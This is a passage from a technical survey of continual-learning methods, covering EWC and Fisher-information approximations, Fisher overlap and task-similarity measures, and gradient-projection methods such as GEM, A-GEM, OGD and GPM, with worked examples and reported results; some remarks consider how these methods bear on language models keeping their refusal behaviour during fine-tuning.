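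Van de Ven divided CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into five tasks of two classes each. A network learned the tasks in turn, with a separate output layer for each. The table shows accuracy after the last task, averaged over all five tasks and 30 runs, with the best λ for each version.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Standard error | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 84.91 | 0.65 | 972 |
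| Exact, on 500 examples | 84.57 | 0.72 | 668 |
| Sampled | 83.77 | 0.72 | 817 |
| Empirical | 83.28 | 0.77 | 817 |
| Batched (128 examples) | 83.38 | 0.66 | 667 |
| No EWC | 69.53 | 1.34 | 627 |

Every version of EWC raised accuracy by about 14 or 15 points. Van de Ven concludes that the exact version is substantially better than the others, and recommends saving time by using fewer examples rather than a cruder formula. The evidence for that ranking is much weaker than the evidence that EWC helps, because the largest gap, 1.63 points between the exact and empirical versions, is only about 1.6 standard errors if the runs were independent.

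The choice of version has a larger effect on the λ required. On a similar test with MNIST digits, every version reached about 99% accuracy, compared with 85.4% without EWC, but the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version did. A researcher who takes λ from one paper and code from another could therefore end up with almost no protection against forgetting.

The exact version is rarely practical for language models, because each possible next token counts as a separate output and a vocabulary can contain more than 100,000 tokens. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, therefore used the sampled version as one comparison, drawing one token at each position of the answer. *Fishers for Free?* describes a method that needs less computation because it reuses the running average of squared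 gradients that many training programs already keep to set the size of each step. After rescaling, these numbers can replace the Fisher values in EWC.

### When a good fit hides importance

The empirical Fisher can be much smaller than the true Fisher even when a model predicts the labels well. This weakens one argument for using it, which is that a well-trained model's predictions approach the true labels, so using the labels should make little difference. In the logistic model, if the correct output is a refusal and x = 1, the empirical value is (1 − p)². At p = 0.5 this is 0.25, the same as the true Fisher value. At p = 0.99 it is 0.0001, about a hundredth of the true value of 0.0099. A larger λ can't correct this, because the shortfall is different for each example.

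The empirical Fisher is zero when the model fits the data perfectly. In the earlier two-parameter network, both parameters were 1 and the old example had inputs (1, 1) and a target of 2. If the output is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, half the squared error equals the negative log-probability up to a constant. Targets drawn from this distribution give an average squared error of 1, so every entry of the true Fisher matrix is 1. But the recorded target equals the output, so the error and every entry of the empirical Fisher are zero. EWC using the empirical Fisher would therefore not protect the old example.

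*World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports that when the squared gradients were computed after training had converged, the EWC penalty was only about a ten-thousandth of the main loss and had no effect. The workaround was to compute them during the tenth pass through the data, while the gradients were still sizeable.

*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) proposes a different fix. It reverses the sign of every logit (the raw score a classifier gives each class before converting the scores to probabilities) when computing importance. A confident correct prediction then looks like a confident mistake and produces a large gradient. In the two-outcome example, the value at p = 0.99 rises from 0.0001 to 0.98. The result is no longer an estimate of the Fisher matrix, and it gives the most weight to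 the examples that the model classifies correctly with the most confidence.

The gains were large. In one test, a network learned 50 classes of CIFAR-100 photographs and then five more groups of ten. Its final accuracy on all 100 classes was 14.61% with ordinary EWC and 50.23% with reversed logits. Some of that difference may come from a weak baseline, because Liu and Chang used PyCIL, one of the libraries that use the batched version.

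Wiest traces the problem to a more general cause, which is that the empirical Fisher weights each example by the squared size of its error signal at the network's output. Examples that the model fits well therefore contribute little to the importance scores, while mislabelled ones contribute a lot. When Wiest trained a small classifier on 512 points with 5% of the labels flipped, the mislabelled points accounted for 78% of the total importance. Dividing out the size of the error signal cut their share to 5%.

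On ImageNet-R, an image benchmark, this correction raised accuracy by 2.00 points over EWC (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). On language tasks from TRACE, the corrected and uncorrected versions performed about the same.

### Two other importance measures

Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses use the same kind of penalty as EWC but measure importance differently. Benzing found that both importance measures are close to the square root of the Fisher values.

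Synaptic Intelligence tracks how much each parameter contributes to lowering the loss during training. At each step it multiplies the slope of the loss with respect to the parameter by the parameter's change, then sums these products over training and reverses the sign. If the steps are small and the slopes accurate, all the parameters' contributions add up to the total fall in the loss. The method then divides each contribution by the sum of a small constant and the square of the distance the parameter moved.

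In practice, each slope is measured on a small batch of examples, so the measured value is s + e, where s is the true slope and e is random error. The same batch also determines the step, so the product of slope and step contains (s + e)². This averages to s² plus the average of e², so the errors don't cancel out. In Benzing's experiments, the part due to error was five to six times larger than the rest.

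The square root comes from the training algorithm. Synaptic Intelligence normally uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by √v, where v is a running average of the squared slopes. The product of slope and step is then roughly the squared slope divided by √v, and these products add up over training to something close to v/√v, which is √v. Since v approximates the Fisher value, Synaptic Intelligence approximates its square root.

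Benzing tested this explanation by separating the two parts. On a sequence of CIFAR tasks, Synaptic Intelligence scored 74.4%, a version without the error scored 72.5%, and a version with only the error scored 75.1%. The method therefore works mainly because of the error, not because it tracks each parameter's contribution. If the explanation is right, the method should also do worse with large batches, which have less random error. With batches of 2,048 examples instead of 256, its score fell to 70.0%, while a method Benzing designed to directly measure the square root scored 74.4%.

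Memory Aware Synapses measures how much the network's output changes when a parameter changes. After training, it sums the squares of the output probabilities, computes the slope of that sum with respect to each parameter, and averages the slope's absolute value over the inputs. This requires no labels. When the model is confident, one output dominates, and the result is nearly proportional to the average absolute slope of that output's log-probability. The Fisher value is the average squared slope of the log-probability. If the slopes are normally distributed around zero, their average absolute value is about 0.8 times the square root of the Fisher value. Benzing measured correlations between Memory Aware Synapses and the square root of the Fisher of about 0.9 on permuted MNIST and close to 1 on CIFAR.

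Taking the square root of the Fisher information narrows the range of importance values, so 100 and 1 become 10 and 1. No clear theory justifies this, but it does no obvious harm. On CIFAR, Memory Aware Synapses scored 73.7%, the square root of the Fisher 73.5%, and the Fisher itself 73.1%. The three methods measure nearly the same thing, so their agreement that a parameter is important adds little to the evidence from any one of them.

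Liu and Chang found a much larger difference between the methods. In their 50-class test, Memory Aware Synapses reached 35.37% and EWC reached 14.61%. The difference may be larger because Benzing computed the Fisher from the model's own predictions, while Liu and Chang's EWC used the correct labels, so examples the model classified confidently contributed little. They also criticise Memory Aware Synapses for protecting weights that don't matter. They apply it to logits instead of probabilities, so weights that produce a large negative logit count as important even though that logit barely affects the probabilities.

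### What the diagonal leaves out

The full Fisher matrix of a model with 8 billion parameters would have 64 quintillion entries. Keeping only the diagonal reduces this to 8 billion but discards the information about how parameters interact.

In the two-parameter network, using only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix can overestimate or underestimate the divergence. Every entry of the full matrix is 1. Moving from (1, 1) to (3, −1) leaves the old output unchanged, and the full matrix correctly gives a divergence of zero, but the diagonal alone gives ½ × (2² + 2²) = 4. Raising both parameters by 1 produces a true divergence of 2, but the diagonal gives 1.

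These errors change what the network learns. When the network trains on the new example, EWC with the full Fisher matrix reaches (3, −1), which fits both examples. With only the diagonal and λ = 1, it stops at (2, 1), and the second parameter stays at 1, as in plain training. The network then outputs 2 instead of 3 on the new example, and 3 instead of 2 on the old one.

*Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (De Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun et al., 2026) compared the diagonal of the Fisher matrix with the full matrix in a network small enough to compute both. Their similarity was about 0.09, where 1 would mean that the two matrices were proportional. The network forgot less when trained with EWC using the diagonal than with plain training, and it forgot even less when EWC used the full matrix.

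Kronecker factoring is a compromise between using the full Fisher matrix and using only its diagonal. It approximates each layer's part of the matrix with two smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. This keeps interactions between weights in the same layer but ignores those between layers. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the two factors together have 33.6 million entries, compared with 16.8 million for the diagonal and about 281 trillion for the layer's full block.

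*Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ritter, Botev and Barber, 2018) used Kronecker factoring to keep accuracy above 90% across 50 permuted MNIST tasks. *Laplace Redux* (2021) compared Kronecker factoring with a diagonal version on ten such tasks, and Kronecker factoring did best, at about 96%. Benzing's diagonal EWC reached 97.1% on ten permuted MNIST tasks, but in a different setup, so comparing scores across papers doesn't show how much the factoring helps. *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) still says that the diagonal version is often a poor choice and that Kronecker factoring is significantly better in practice.

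Even the full Fisher matrix doesn't prevent forgetting in every setting. De Haan and colleagues tested networks that had to choose among the classes from every task without being told which task an image came from. On MNIST digits split into tasks, EWC scored 19.8%, compared with 19.3% for plain training and 98.2% for joint training. The full Fisher also failed in their smaller experiment. Training on new classes lowers the scores of old ones by an amount that differs for each example, and the penalty can't cancel this effect because it depends only on the parameters. A chat model is closer to this setting than to van de Ven's tests with separate output layers, because it uses the same outputs for every request.

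Fisher values also go out of date, because EWC computes them once, at the old parameters, and keeps using them as training changes the parameters. De Haan and colleagues suspect that this is why their method, which recomputes part of this information during training, preserved more accuracy on the old task than the stored full matrix did. In the logistic example, EWC would still use 0.0099 after the true value had risen to 0.25.

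## What does the overlap of two Fisher matrices measure?

EWC uses only the old objective's Fisher matrix. Comparing that matrix with the new objective's gives an estimate of how far the two objectives depend on the same parameters. If they depend on different ones, training on the new objective should not change the old behaviour. A high overlap is much harder to interpret, and attempts to predict forgetting from such comparisons have had mixed results.

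### The definition

Kirkpatrick and colleagues defined a score called Fisher overlap in the appendix to their EWC paper. To compute it, divide each matrix by its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries), so that both have a trace of 1. Call the results F₁ and F₂. Their squared Fréchet distance, which measures how far apart they are, is

d² = ½ tr(F₁ + F₂ − 2(F₁F₂)^½),

where tr is the trace and (F₁F₂)^½ is the matrix that gives F₁F₂ when multiplied by itself. The overlap is 1 − d². Because both traces are 1, this simplifies to tr((F₁F₂)^½). It is 1 when the original matrices are multiples of each other, and 0 when the two objectives depend on entirely separate directions in parameter space.

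For diagonal matrices, the overlap is the sum of √(f₁f₂) over the parameters, where f₁ and f₂ are a parameter's scaled importance values for the old and new objectives. Suppose three parameters have values of 0.64, 0.36 and 0 for the old objective, and 0.36, 0 and 0.64 for the new one. Only the first parameter has a nonzero value for both, so the overlap is √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48.

The appendix also gives a second formula for d², which is half the norm of F₁^½ − F₂^½ (the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries). The norm should be squared. Without the square, two objectives that share no parameters would have an overlap of 0.29 instead of 0. Even with the square, the two formulas agree only if the matrices commute (F₁F₂ = F₂F₁), which is always true of diagonal matrices but often not of full ones. In the earlier two-parameter network, where the old example has inputs (1,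 1) and the new one has inputs (1, 0), the first formula gives an overlap of 0.71 and the squared version of the second gives 0.5.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the score to measure how much two tasks shared weights in a network trained with EWC. The network had six hidden layers and learned permuted MNIST tasks. When the tasks differed only in how they shuffled an 8-by-8-pixel square in the middle of the image, the network used similar weights for both at every depth. When the shuffled square was 26 by 26 pixels, nearly the whole image, the overlap was much lower in the early layers, but the network still used similar weights for both tasks near the output. Kirkpatrick and colleagues attribute this pattern to the tasks having very different inputs but the same ten labels.

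High overlap in this experiment showed that the tasks shared weights. It was not a sign of damage, since EWC was preserving the old task. The scores were also measured on a network that had already learned both tasks, so they did not predict the outcome of that training.

### What the score leaves out

Fisher overlap doesn't depend on where each objective's best parameters lie. Suppose the new example in the two-parameter network has the same inputs as the old one, (1, 1). The two Fisher matrices are then identical and the overlap is 1, whatever the new target is. If the new target is also 2, training changes nothing. If it is 3, training raises the old loss from 0 to 0.5, and if it is 12, to 50.

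The same problem arises with refusals. In the logistic model, the Fisher information is x²p(1 − p), which is the same whether the model refuses 99% of the time or 1% of the time. An objective that teaches a model to refuse certain requests could therefore have an overlap of 1 with an objective that teaches it to answer them.

If both losses are quadratic, with curvature equal to their Fisher matrices, an overlap of exactly 0 means that plain gradient steps on the new objective move the parameters only in directions that don't affect the old one. In this case, some overlap is necessary for forgetting but not sufficient.

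Using only the diagonals of the Fisher matrices can overstate their overlap. Suppose the old example has inputs (1, 1) and the new one has inputs (1, −1). After scaling, every entry of the old Fisher matrix is ½, while the new one has ½ on the diagonal and −½ elsewhere. The diagonals are identical, so the diagonal overlap is 1. But the product of the full matrices is zero, so the true overlap is 0. Training on the new example raises one parameter and lowers the other by the same amount, so the old output doesn't change. Dropping the off-diagonal entries can raise the overlap but never lower it, so a low diagonal overlap is more reliable than a high one.

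Scaling to a trace of 1 also discards how sensitive each objective is. Importance values of 64, 36 and 0 give the same overlap as 0.64, 0.36 and 0. But under the quadratic rule, moving the first parameter by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.32 in the first case and 0.0032 in the second. The Overlap Score, a newer measure for language models, has a similar name but measures how far a fine-tuning update moves along directions that safe behaviour is sensitive to.

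### Task2Vec and the Fisher task distance

Other researchers have used Fisher matrices to measure how similar two tasks are, mainly to choose which trained network to start from when learning a new task. In *TASK2VEC*, Achille, Lam and colleagues represent each image-classification task as a list of numbers. They start with a "probe" network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each task, they train only a new final layer, then compute the diagonal Fisher values of the remaining weights and average them within each filter (a group of weights that responds to one visual pattern). Because every task uses the same probe, the lists can be compared.

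To compare two tasks, Task2Vec divides each entry in both lists by the sum of the two tasks' values for that filter. The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the resulting lists. In the three-parameter example, the lists become (0.64, 1, 0) and (0.36, 0, 1), which have a cosine of 0.18 and a distance of 0.82. The cosine is well below the Fisher overlap of 0.48 because the division gives more weight to the parameters that only one task uses.

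Harder tasks tend to have larger values in their Task2Vec lists, because Fisher values are small where the model is confident. Achille and colleagues found that the overall size of these values correlated with test error. They also used Task2Vec to choose a pretrained network for each of 50 species-recognition tasks. Choosing the network trained on the most similar task gave an average error 43% above that of the best available choice. Always using a general ImageNet network did better, at 30% above the best. Adjusting the distance to favour networks trained on harder tasks reduced the error to 10% above the best.

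In *Fisher Task Distance and Its Applications in Transfer Learning*, Le, Soltani and colleagues (2021) use the same formula as Fisher overlap but compare different matrices. To find the distance from task a to task b, they train one network on each task and compute both networks' diagonal Fisher values on b's test data. They then scale both to a trace of 1 and take the square root of d². For the three-parameter example this gives √0.52, or 0.72. The distance from b to a uses a's test data, so it can be different. This asymmetry is deliberate, because a network trained to recognise ten kinds of object is a better starting point for telling cats from dogs than the reverse. When they repeated the measurements ten times with each of three network designs, the distances varied between designs, but the closest task was always the same.

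Both measures estimate whether learning task a will help with task b, whereas forgetting depends on whether learning b will damage a. Nguyen, Achille and colleagues point out in *Toward Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2019) that Task2Vec treats two yes-or-no tasks with reversed labels as similar. That is reasonable if each task has its own output layer, because only that layer has to change, but if the tasks share their outputs, the network has to unlearn the first task to learn the second.

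### Does similarity make forgetting worse?

It may seem natural that a network would forget most when the new task is least like the old one. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, found instead that forgetting can be worst at intermediate similarity. They explain this with a simplified network in which only the last layer changes during the second task. The features, which are the values that the earlier layers pass to the last layer, stay fixed. A gradient step on a new example x′ changes the output on an old example x by

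−η × (inner product of the features of x and x′) × (slope of the new loss with respect to the output on x′).

If the tasks are very different, the inner product is small. If the tasks are nearly the same, the network already does well on the new one, so the slope is small. Forgetting is greatest in between, where the inner product and the slope can both be large.

To test this, Ramasesh and colleagues trained networks on a two-class image task, then on blends of that task with a dissimilar one. Forgetting peaked when the old task made up about 10% to 20% of the blend. This test has a confound, because blends with a larger share of the old task also give the network more practice at it. In another experiment, which avoids this confound, they added an "other" category of unrelated images to the first task. The network then represented the second task's images less like the first task's images,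 and it forgot less.

Whether two tasks are similar depends on how the network represents them, which may not match human categories. In an expanded 2021 version of the paper, Ramasesh and colleagues trained networks to classify ten kinds of animal from ImageNet. Accuracy on this task fell by 9 points after training on ten other animals and by 18 points after training on ten man-made objects. When the first task was classifying objects, accuracy fell by 29 points after training on other objects and by 37 after training on animals. Similar tasks therefore caused less forgetting when the first task contained only one of the two groups. When it contained both, accuracy fell slightly more on the group that was more similar to the second task, but the differences were only 2 or 3 points, about the size of the reported uncertainty. Tests on smaller images showed the same reversal. Their explanation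 is that training only on objects does not require a network to represent animals differently from objects, while training on both does.

They measured this internal similarity with a score called trace overlap, which combines the inner products between the two tasks' features. For a linear last layer with squared-error loss, it equals the cosine between the two tasks' Fisher matrices, with each matrix treated as one long list of numbers. The results are directly relevant to Fisher overlap, at least in the last layer.

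Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, separates two kinds of similarity in a linear network. In this model, a few hidden variables generate both the inputs and the correct outputs. The feature similarity, a, is the correlation between how the two tasks generate their inputs, and the readout similarity, b, is the corresponding correlation for outputs. When there are many more inputs than hidden variables, performance on the first task after training on the second is

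1 − a²(a² − 2ab + 1).

A score of 1 means that the network has forgotten nothing, 0 means that it does no better than before any training, and a negative score means that it does worse. The formula gives these values:

| Feature similarity | Readout similarity 0 | Readout similarity 0.5 | Readout similarity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Forgetting is worst when familiar inputs need new outputs. It peaks at intermediate feature similarity only if the readout similarity is above about 0.94, and even then the loss is small. Below that threshold, more similar features always mean more forgetting. The Fisher matrix in this model depends only on the inputs, so Fisher overlap can't be used to distinguish the three cases in the bottom row. The overlap is 1 in all of them, while performance on the old task ranges from −1 to 1.

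Hiratani found a similar pattern in a network with a hidden layer, trained on handwritten digits. Shuffling the pixels caused little forgetting, but keeping the images and changing the required outputs left the network worse at the first task than it was before any training. Permuted MNIST, the shuffled-pixel test that supplied much of the early evidence for EWC, is therefore one of the milder tests of forgetting. Hiratani did not test language models, but benign fine-tuning might be closer to the case with changed outputs if a model represents the new prompts much like the requests it learned to refuse, and is trained to comply with all of them.

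In the linear model, a penalty based on the full Fisher matrix preserved nearly all of the old performance unless the two tasks' features were almost identical. A diagonal penalty was much less reliable there, but in the digit network it performed almost as well as a penalty that kept interactions within each layer.

Separating inputs from outputs helps explain some newer results. *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* (2026) found that two of ten robot tasks accounted for more than half of the forgetting, even though the robot kept practising some old examples. The paper attributes this to tasks that have similar images and instructions but require different actions. In *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026), the inputs stayed the same while the targets varied from identical to opposite, and opposite targets caused the most forgetting.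 *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) gives a related explanation for why forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity, which is that tasks interfere most when they use the same internal features in incompatible ways.

Not every experiment finds such a peak. In *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), a network learned several tasks, and the last one varied in how many classes it shared with the first. The fewer classes they shared, the more the network forgot. Shared classes make both the inputs and the required outputs more alike, so this experiment doesn't show which kind of similarity protected the first task.

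### Testing overlap as a predictor

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether Task2Vec distance predicts how well a network learns a sequence of tasks. They built 45 yes-or-no tasks from pairs of classes in MNIST and another 45 from CIFAR-10. They trained networks on sequences of five tasks using methods designed to limit forgetting, including Synaptic Intelligence. For each sequence, they added up the distances between consecutive tasks and compared the total with the final error.

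On CIFAR-10, longer total distances correlated with slightly higher errors (0.30 and 0.21 for the two methods tested). On MNIST, the relationship was not significant. But some sets of tasks are harder than others, so Nguyen and colleagues also tested all 120 orders of one set of five tasks. Across 11 combinations of method, network and dataset, four correlations were significantly negative, between −0.20 and −0.26, and none was significantly positive. This means that placing dissimilar tasks next to each other was sometimes associated with lower error.

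The total difficulty of the tasks, also estimated from Task2Vec, predicted final error much better on CIFAR-10, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.69. This is partly because final error includes errors on hard tasks that the network never learned well, as well as errors from forgetting. In one sequence, a network trained with Synaptic Intelligence forgot little but learned the later tasks poorly. Comparing only consecutive tasks may also have hidden some effects, since learning a new task sometimes damaged the previous one while improving an earlier one.

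*Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) had more success with a measure of how strongly two tasks are coupled, computed before training on the second. Unlike Fisher overlap, this measure is not scaled to remove differences in size. On ten pairs of MNIST tasks, with three runs each, its rank correlation with forgetting was 0.88, where 1 means the rankings match exactly. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was only 0.36 and could have been due to chance (p = 0.053). One reason may be that the directions in which the first task is most vulnerable change during later training. They turned by an average of 26 degrees after four more MNIST tasks, and by 34 degrees on CIFAR-10.

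There is also some evidence from language models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), which examined how learning new facts affects old ones. When the subjects of the new facts were random identifier strings, which a model represents very differently from real people and places, forgetting stayed at 0 to 4 points even after a million new facts. With meaningful subjects, forgetting grew sharply. At 10,000 new facts, four kinds of subject ranked in the same order by forgetting as by their overlap with known subjects in the original model. Four conditions are too few to show how accurately overlap predicts forgetting in general. The proposed explanation also includes the model's confidence, because a fact survives more interference if the model strongly prefers the right answer to the alternatives.

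*Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) compares the main directions of two tasks' gradients. In its LoRA experiments, forgetting increased as those directions became more separate, so low overlap does not always mean less forgetting.

In the broadest test on language models, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026, *Geometry Conflict*) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sequences of subjects and skills. They used the same kind of distance as Kirkpatrick and colleagues, but applied it to the changes that training made to the weights instead of to Fisher matrices. For each layer, they multiplied the transpose of the matrix of changes by the matrix itself. The product shows the directions in which the layer changed most, and they measured the distance between the products for different tasks.

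Distances between pairs of tasks predicted forgetting poorly, with an overall rank correlation of 0.30. The size of the weight changes did better, at 0.48. The best predictor, at 0.59, compared the tasks' changes with the total change the model had accumulated so far. In a separate analysis of individual pairs, the correlation was about 0.3 for models of up to 4 billion parameters but only 0.02 for the largest. The correlation for the comparison with accumulated change rose with model size, from 0.16 in the smallest model to 0.86 in the largest. Wang and colleagues conclude that forgetting depends on how an update fits the model's current state, not just on how two tasks compare in isolation. Their measures require the finished weight changes, so they can't be used to screen a dataset before training on it.

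## What do gradients reveal about interference, and can projection prevent it?

The gradients of the old and new losses show whether training on the new objective will help or damage the old one, at least for the next small step. Fisher overlap can't distinguish these two cases. Gradient projection uses the gradients to correct a harmful step before it happens, by removing the part that would change the old objective.

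### The first-order rule

Let g_A be the gradient of the old loss and g_B the gradient of the new one, both at the current parameters θ. A gradient step on the new task changes the parameters by −ηg_B, where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the change in any loss is roughly the sum of each slope times its parameter's change. The old loss therefore changes by

L_A(θ − ηg_B) − L_A(θ) ≈ −η × (g_A · g_B),

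where g_A · g_B is the inner product of the two gradients. If it is positive, a small step on the new task also lowers the old loss. If it is negative, the step raises the old loss, and the two objectives are in gradient conflict.

In the two-parameter network, the inner product is −1 after the first step on the new example. With a learning rate of 0.01, the rule predicts that the next step will raise the old loss by 0.01, and the true rise is 0.01005. With a learning rate of 0.5, the predicted rise is 0.5 and the true rise is 0.625. The difference is the second-order term, ½η²g_BᵀHg_B, where H is the Hessian of the old loss. This term grows with the square of the learning rate, so the rule is less accurate for larger steps.

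The sign of the inner product depends on the new example's target, which Fisher information does not take into account. If that target were 1 instead of 3, the new gradient at the same point would be (1, 0) and the inner product would be +1, so a small step on the new example would reduce the old loss.

The rule covers one step, and both gradients change during training. As w₁ moves from 1 to 3 in the example, the inner product starts at 0, falls to −1 halfway, and returns to 0 when the network fits the new example. Measuring it only at the start or the end would show no conflict, even though the old loss rises from 0 to 2. Likewise, a language model that already refuses harmful requests reliably has a gradient close to zero on those requests before fine-tuning, so a single early measurement can miss most of the later conflict.

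### Cosine similarity and noisy gradients

Researchers often report the cosine similarity of two gradients, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It always lies between −1 and 1, so it is easier to compare across layers and models, but it doesn't depend on the gradients' lengths. The gradients (1, −2) and (1, 1) have an inner product of −1 and a cosine of −0.32. If the second gradient shrinks to (0.01, 0.01), the cosine is still −0.32, but the predicted damage is a hundred times smaller.

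Noise also affects the two measures differently. In practice, each gradient is computed from a small batch of examples, so it equals the true gradient plus a random error. If the batches for the two tasks are independent, the errors cancel out of the inner product on average, although any single measurement can have the wrong sign. But the errors also make the measured gradients longer on average, which pulls the cosine toward zero. Suppose the squared length of the error is nine times that of the true gradient for both tasks. Each measured gradient is then about √10 times too long, and a true cosine of −0.5 appears as about −0.05. A cosine near zero can therefore result from small batches even when the objectives conflict substantially.

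### Gradient episodic memory

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato turned the first-order rule into a training method called gradient episodic memory, or GEM. It stores some examples from each old task. At every step on the new task, it uses the current parameters to compute the new task's gradient g and the gradient g_k of the loss on each old task's stored examples. If g has a negative inner product with any g_k, GEM replaces g with the closest vector that has no negative inner products with the old gradients. Otherwise, it uses g unchanged.

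The replacement for g equals g plus a non-negative multiple of each old gradient. GEM therefore computes only one number per old task to find it, at most 19 in a sequence of 20 tasks, even for a network with over a million parameters. The slow part is recomputing every old gradient at every step. Training on 20 permuted MNIST tasks took 77 seconds with GEM and 11 seconds without it.

GEM allows old losses to fall, so later training can improve earlier tasks. On the rotated digits, after one pass over the data, GEM reached an average accuracy of 0.86, compared with 0.83 for joint training, and a backward transfer of +0.05. On 20 tasks made from CIFAR-100 photographs, GEM's accuracy rose with the number of stored examples, from 0.49 with 200 to 0.65 with 5,120.

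### Averaged GEM

Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, reduced the cost by replacing GEM's separate checks with a single one. A-GEM draws a random batch from the stored examples of all the old tasks and computes one reference gradient, g_ref. If g · g_ref is negative, the step uses

g̃ = g − [(g · g_ref) / (g_ref · g_ref)] × g_ref.

Suppose the new gradient is (1, −2) and the old one is (1, 1). Their inner product is 1 − 2 = −1, so an ordinary step would raise the old loss. The inner product of the old gradient with itself is 2, so the projected gradient is (1, −2) + ½ × (1, 1) = (1.5, −1.5). Its inner product with (1, 1) is zero, so a step using the projected gradient leaves the old loss unchanged to first order.

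The projected step still helps the new task. Its inner product with the new task's gradient is 1.5 + 3 = 4.5, compared with 5 for the unprojected step, so it keeps 90% of the expected progress. In general, projection keeps a fraction 1 − c² of the progress, where c is the cosine between the two tasks' gradients. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the projected step is zero and the model can't learn the new task this way.

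Averaging the old tasks' gradients can hide damage to one of the tasks. Suppose two old tasks have gradients (3, 0) and (−1, 0), and the new gradient is (1, 0). The average old gradient is also (1, 0), so A-GEM accepts the step, which helps one old task and harms the other. GEM would block the step. If the harmed task were refusal, a model could lose that behavior while its average performance on old tasks improved.

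GEM and A-GEM performed similarly in Chaudhry and colleagues' tests, which allowed one pass over each of 17 tasks. On permuted MNIST, GEM reached 89.5% accuracy and A-GEM 89.1%, compared with 47.9% for plain training and 95.3% for joint training. On CIFAR-100, GEM reached 61.2% and A-GEM 62.3%. Chaudhry and colleagues describe A-GEM as about 100 times faster than GEM, but in their reported training times it was about 7 times faster on MNIST and 12 times faster on CIFAR-100. A-GEM also needs to store only one old gradient, rather than one per old task.

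### Orthogonal gradient descent

GEM and A-GEM share a weakness with the empirical Fisher because all three rely on loss gradients, which are close to zero on examples the model fits well. In the two-parameter network, the old gradient is exactly zero at the start, so A-GEM does not constrain the first step. With a learning rate of 0.5, this step raises the old output from 2 to 3. The projection then keeps the output at 3 instead of returning it to 2, and training ends at (3, 0). The old loss is 0.5, lower than the 2 from plain training.

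*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by storing gradients of the model's outputs instead of its loss. After each task, orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) samples some of the training examples and computes the gradient of the correct class's logit for each one. Before storing each gradient, it subtracts any part that lies along those already stored, so the stored directions are at right angles to one another. During later training, it removes from each new gradient its component along every stored direction.

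In the two-parameter network, the old output's gradient is (1, 1), whatever the error. The new example's gradient at the start is (−2, 0), and removing its component along (1, 1) leaves (−1, 1). Steps in the opposite direction raise w₁ and lower w₂ equally, so training ends at (3, −1), which fits both examples. EWC with the full Fisher matrix found the same solution. OGD and EWC are closely related because, by the quadratic rule, a change at right angles to the gradients of all the outputs produces no KL divergence. OGD forbids any movement along the directions it stores, whereas EWC only penalises it.

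OGD removes a component of the new gradient even when it would have improved the old task, so it gives up the positive backward transfer that GEM allows. It also requires much more storage. Farajtabar and colleagues kept 200 gradients per task, each as large as the network. For a model with 8 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, one gradient takes 16 gigabytes, and the 200 for one task take 3.2 terabytes. Each training step also has to compare the new gradient with every stored one. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) describes both the storage and the computation as proportional to the number of stored gradients times the number of parameters, and *FOGO* (2026) calls them prohibitive for large models.

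In the original tests, a small network learned five permuted MNIST tasks. Its final accuracy on the first task was 79.5% with OGD, 85.5% with A-GEM, 64.5% with EWC and 60.6% with plain training. OGD did better than A-GEM when each task contained different digits and had its own output layer (98.6% against 92.9%). All the methods failed badly when the tasks were very different, such as digits rotated by more than 90 degrees.

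### Gradient projection memory

*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) reduced the storage by using the inputs to each layer instead of storing whole gradients. A layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, so if later training changes W by ΔW, the layer's output on an old input x changes by ΔWx. This change is zero when every row of ΔW is at right angles to x.

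After each task, gradient projection memory (GPM) runs a sample of training examples through the network and records the inputs to each layer. It then applies singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the inputs' total squared size each accounts for. GPM keeps the fewest directions that together account for a chosen share, such as 99%. When training on the next task, it replaces the layer's gradient G with G − GMMᵀ, where M is the matrix whose columns are the kept directions. After that task, GPM adds to M any important directions that M doesn't already cover.

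A layer with 4,096 inputs can have at most 4,096 such directions, so if its weight matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, M never grows larger than that matrix, however many tasks the network learns. On permuted MNIST, GPM used about 400 times less memory than OGD. GPM runs the decomposition only once per task, so it adds little to the training time.

GPM's protection doesn't depend on small steps. If the first layer's output on an old example stays the same, the second layer receives the same input as before, and so on through the network. But the protection is exact only for inputs that lie entirely within the protected directions. Storing directions that capture 99% of the inputs' squared size leaves some room for change, and an old example outside the sample may have inputs that those directions don't cover.

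Saha and colleagues compared the methods on ten permuted MNIST tasks. Replay, which mixes stored old examples into the new training data, had about as much memory as GEM and A-GEM.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Backward transfer | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
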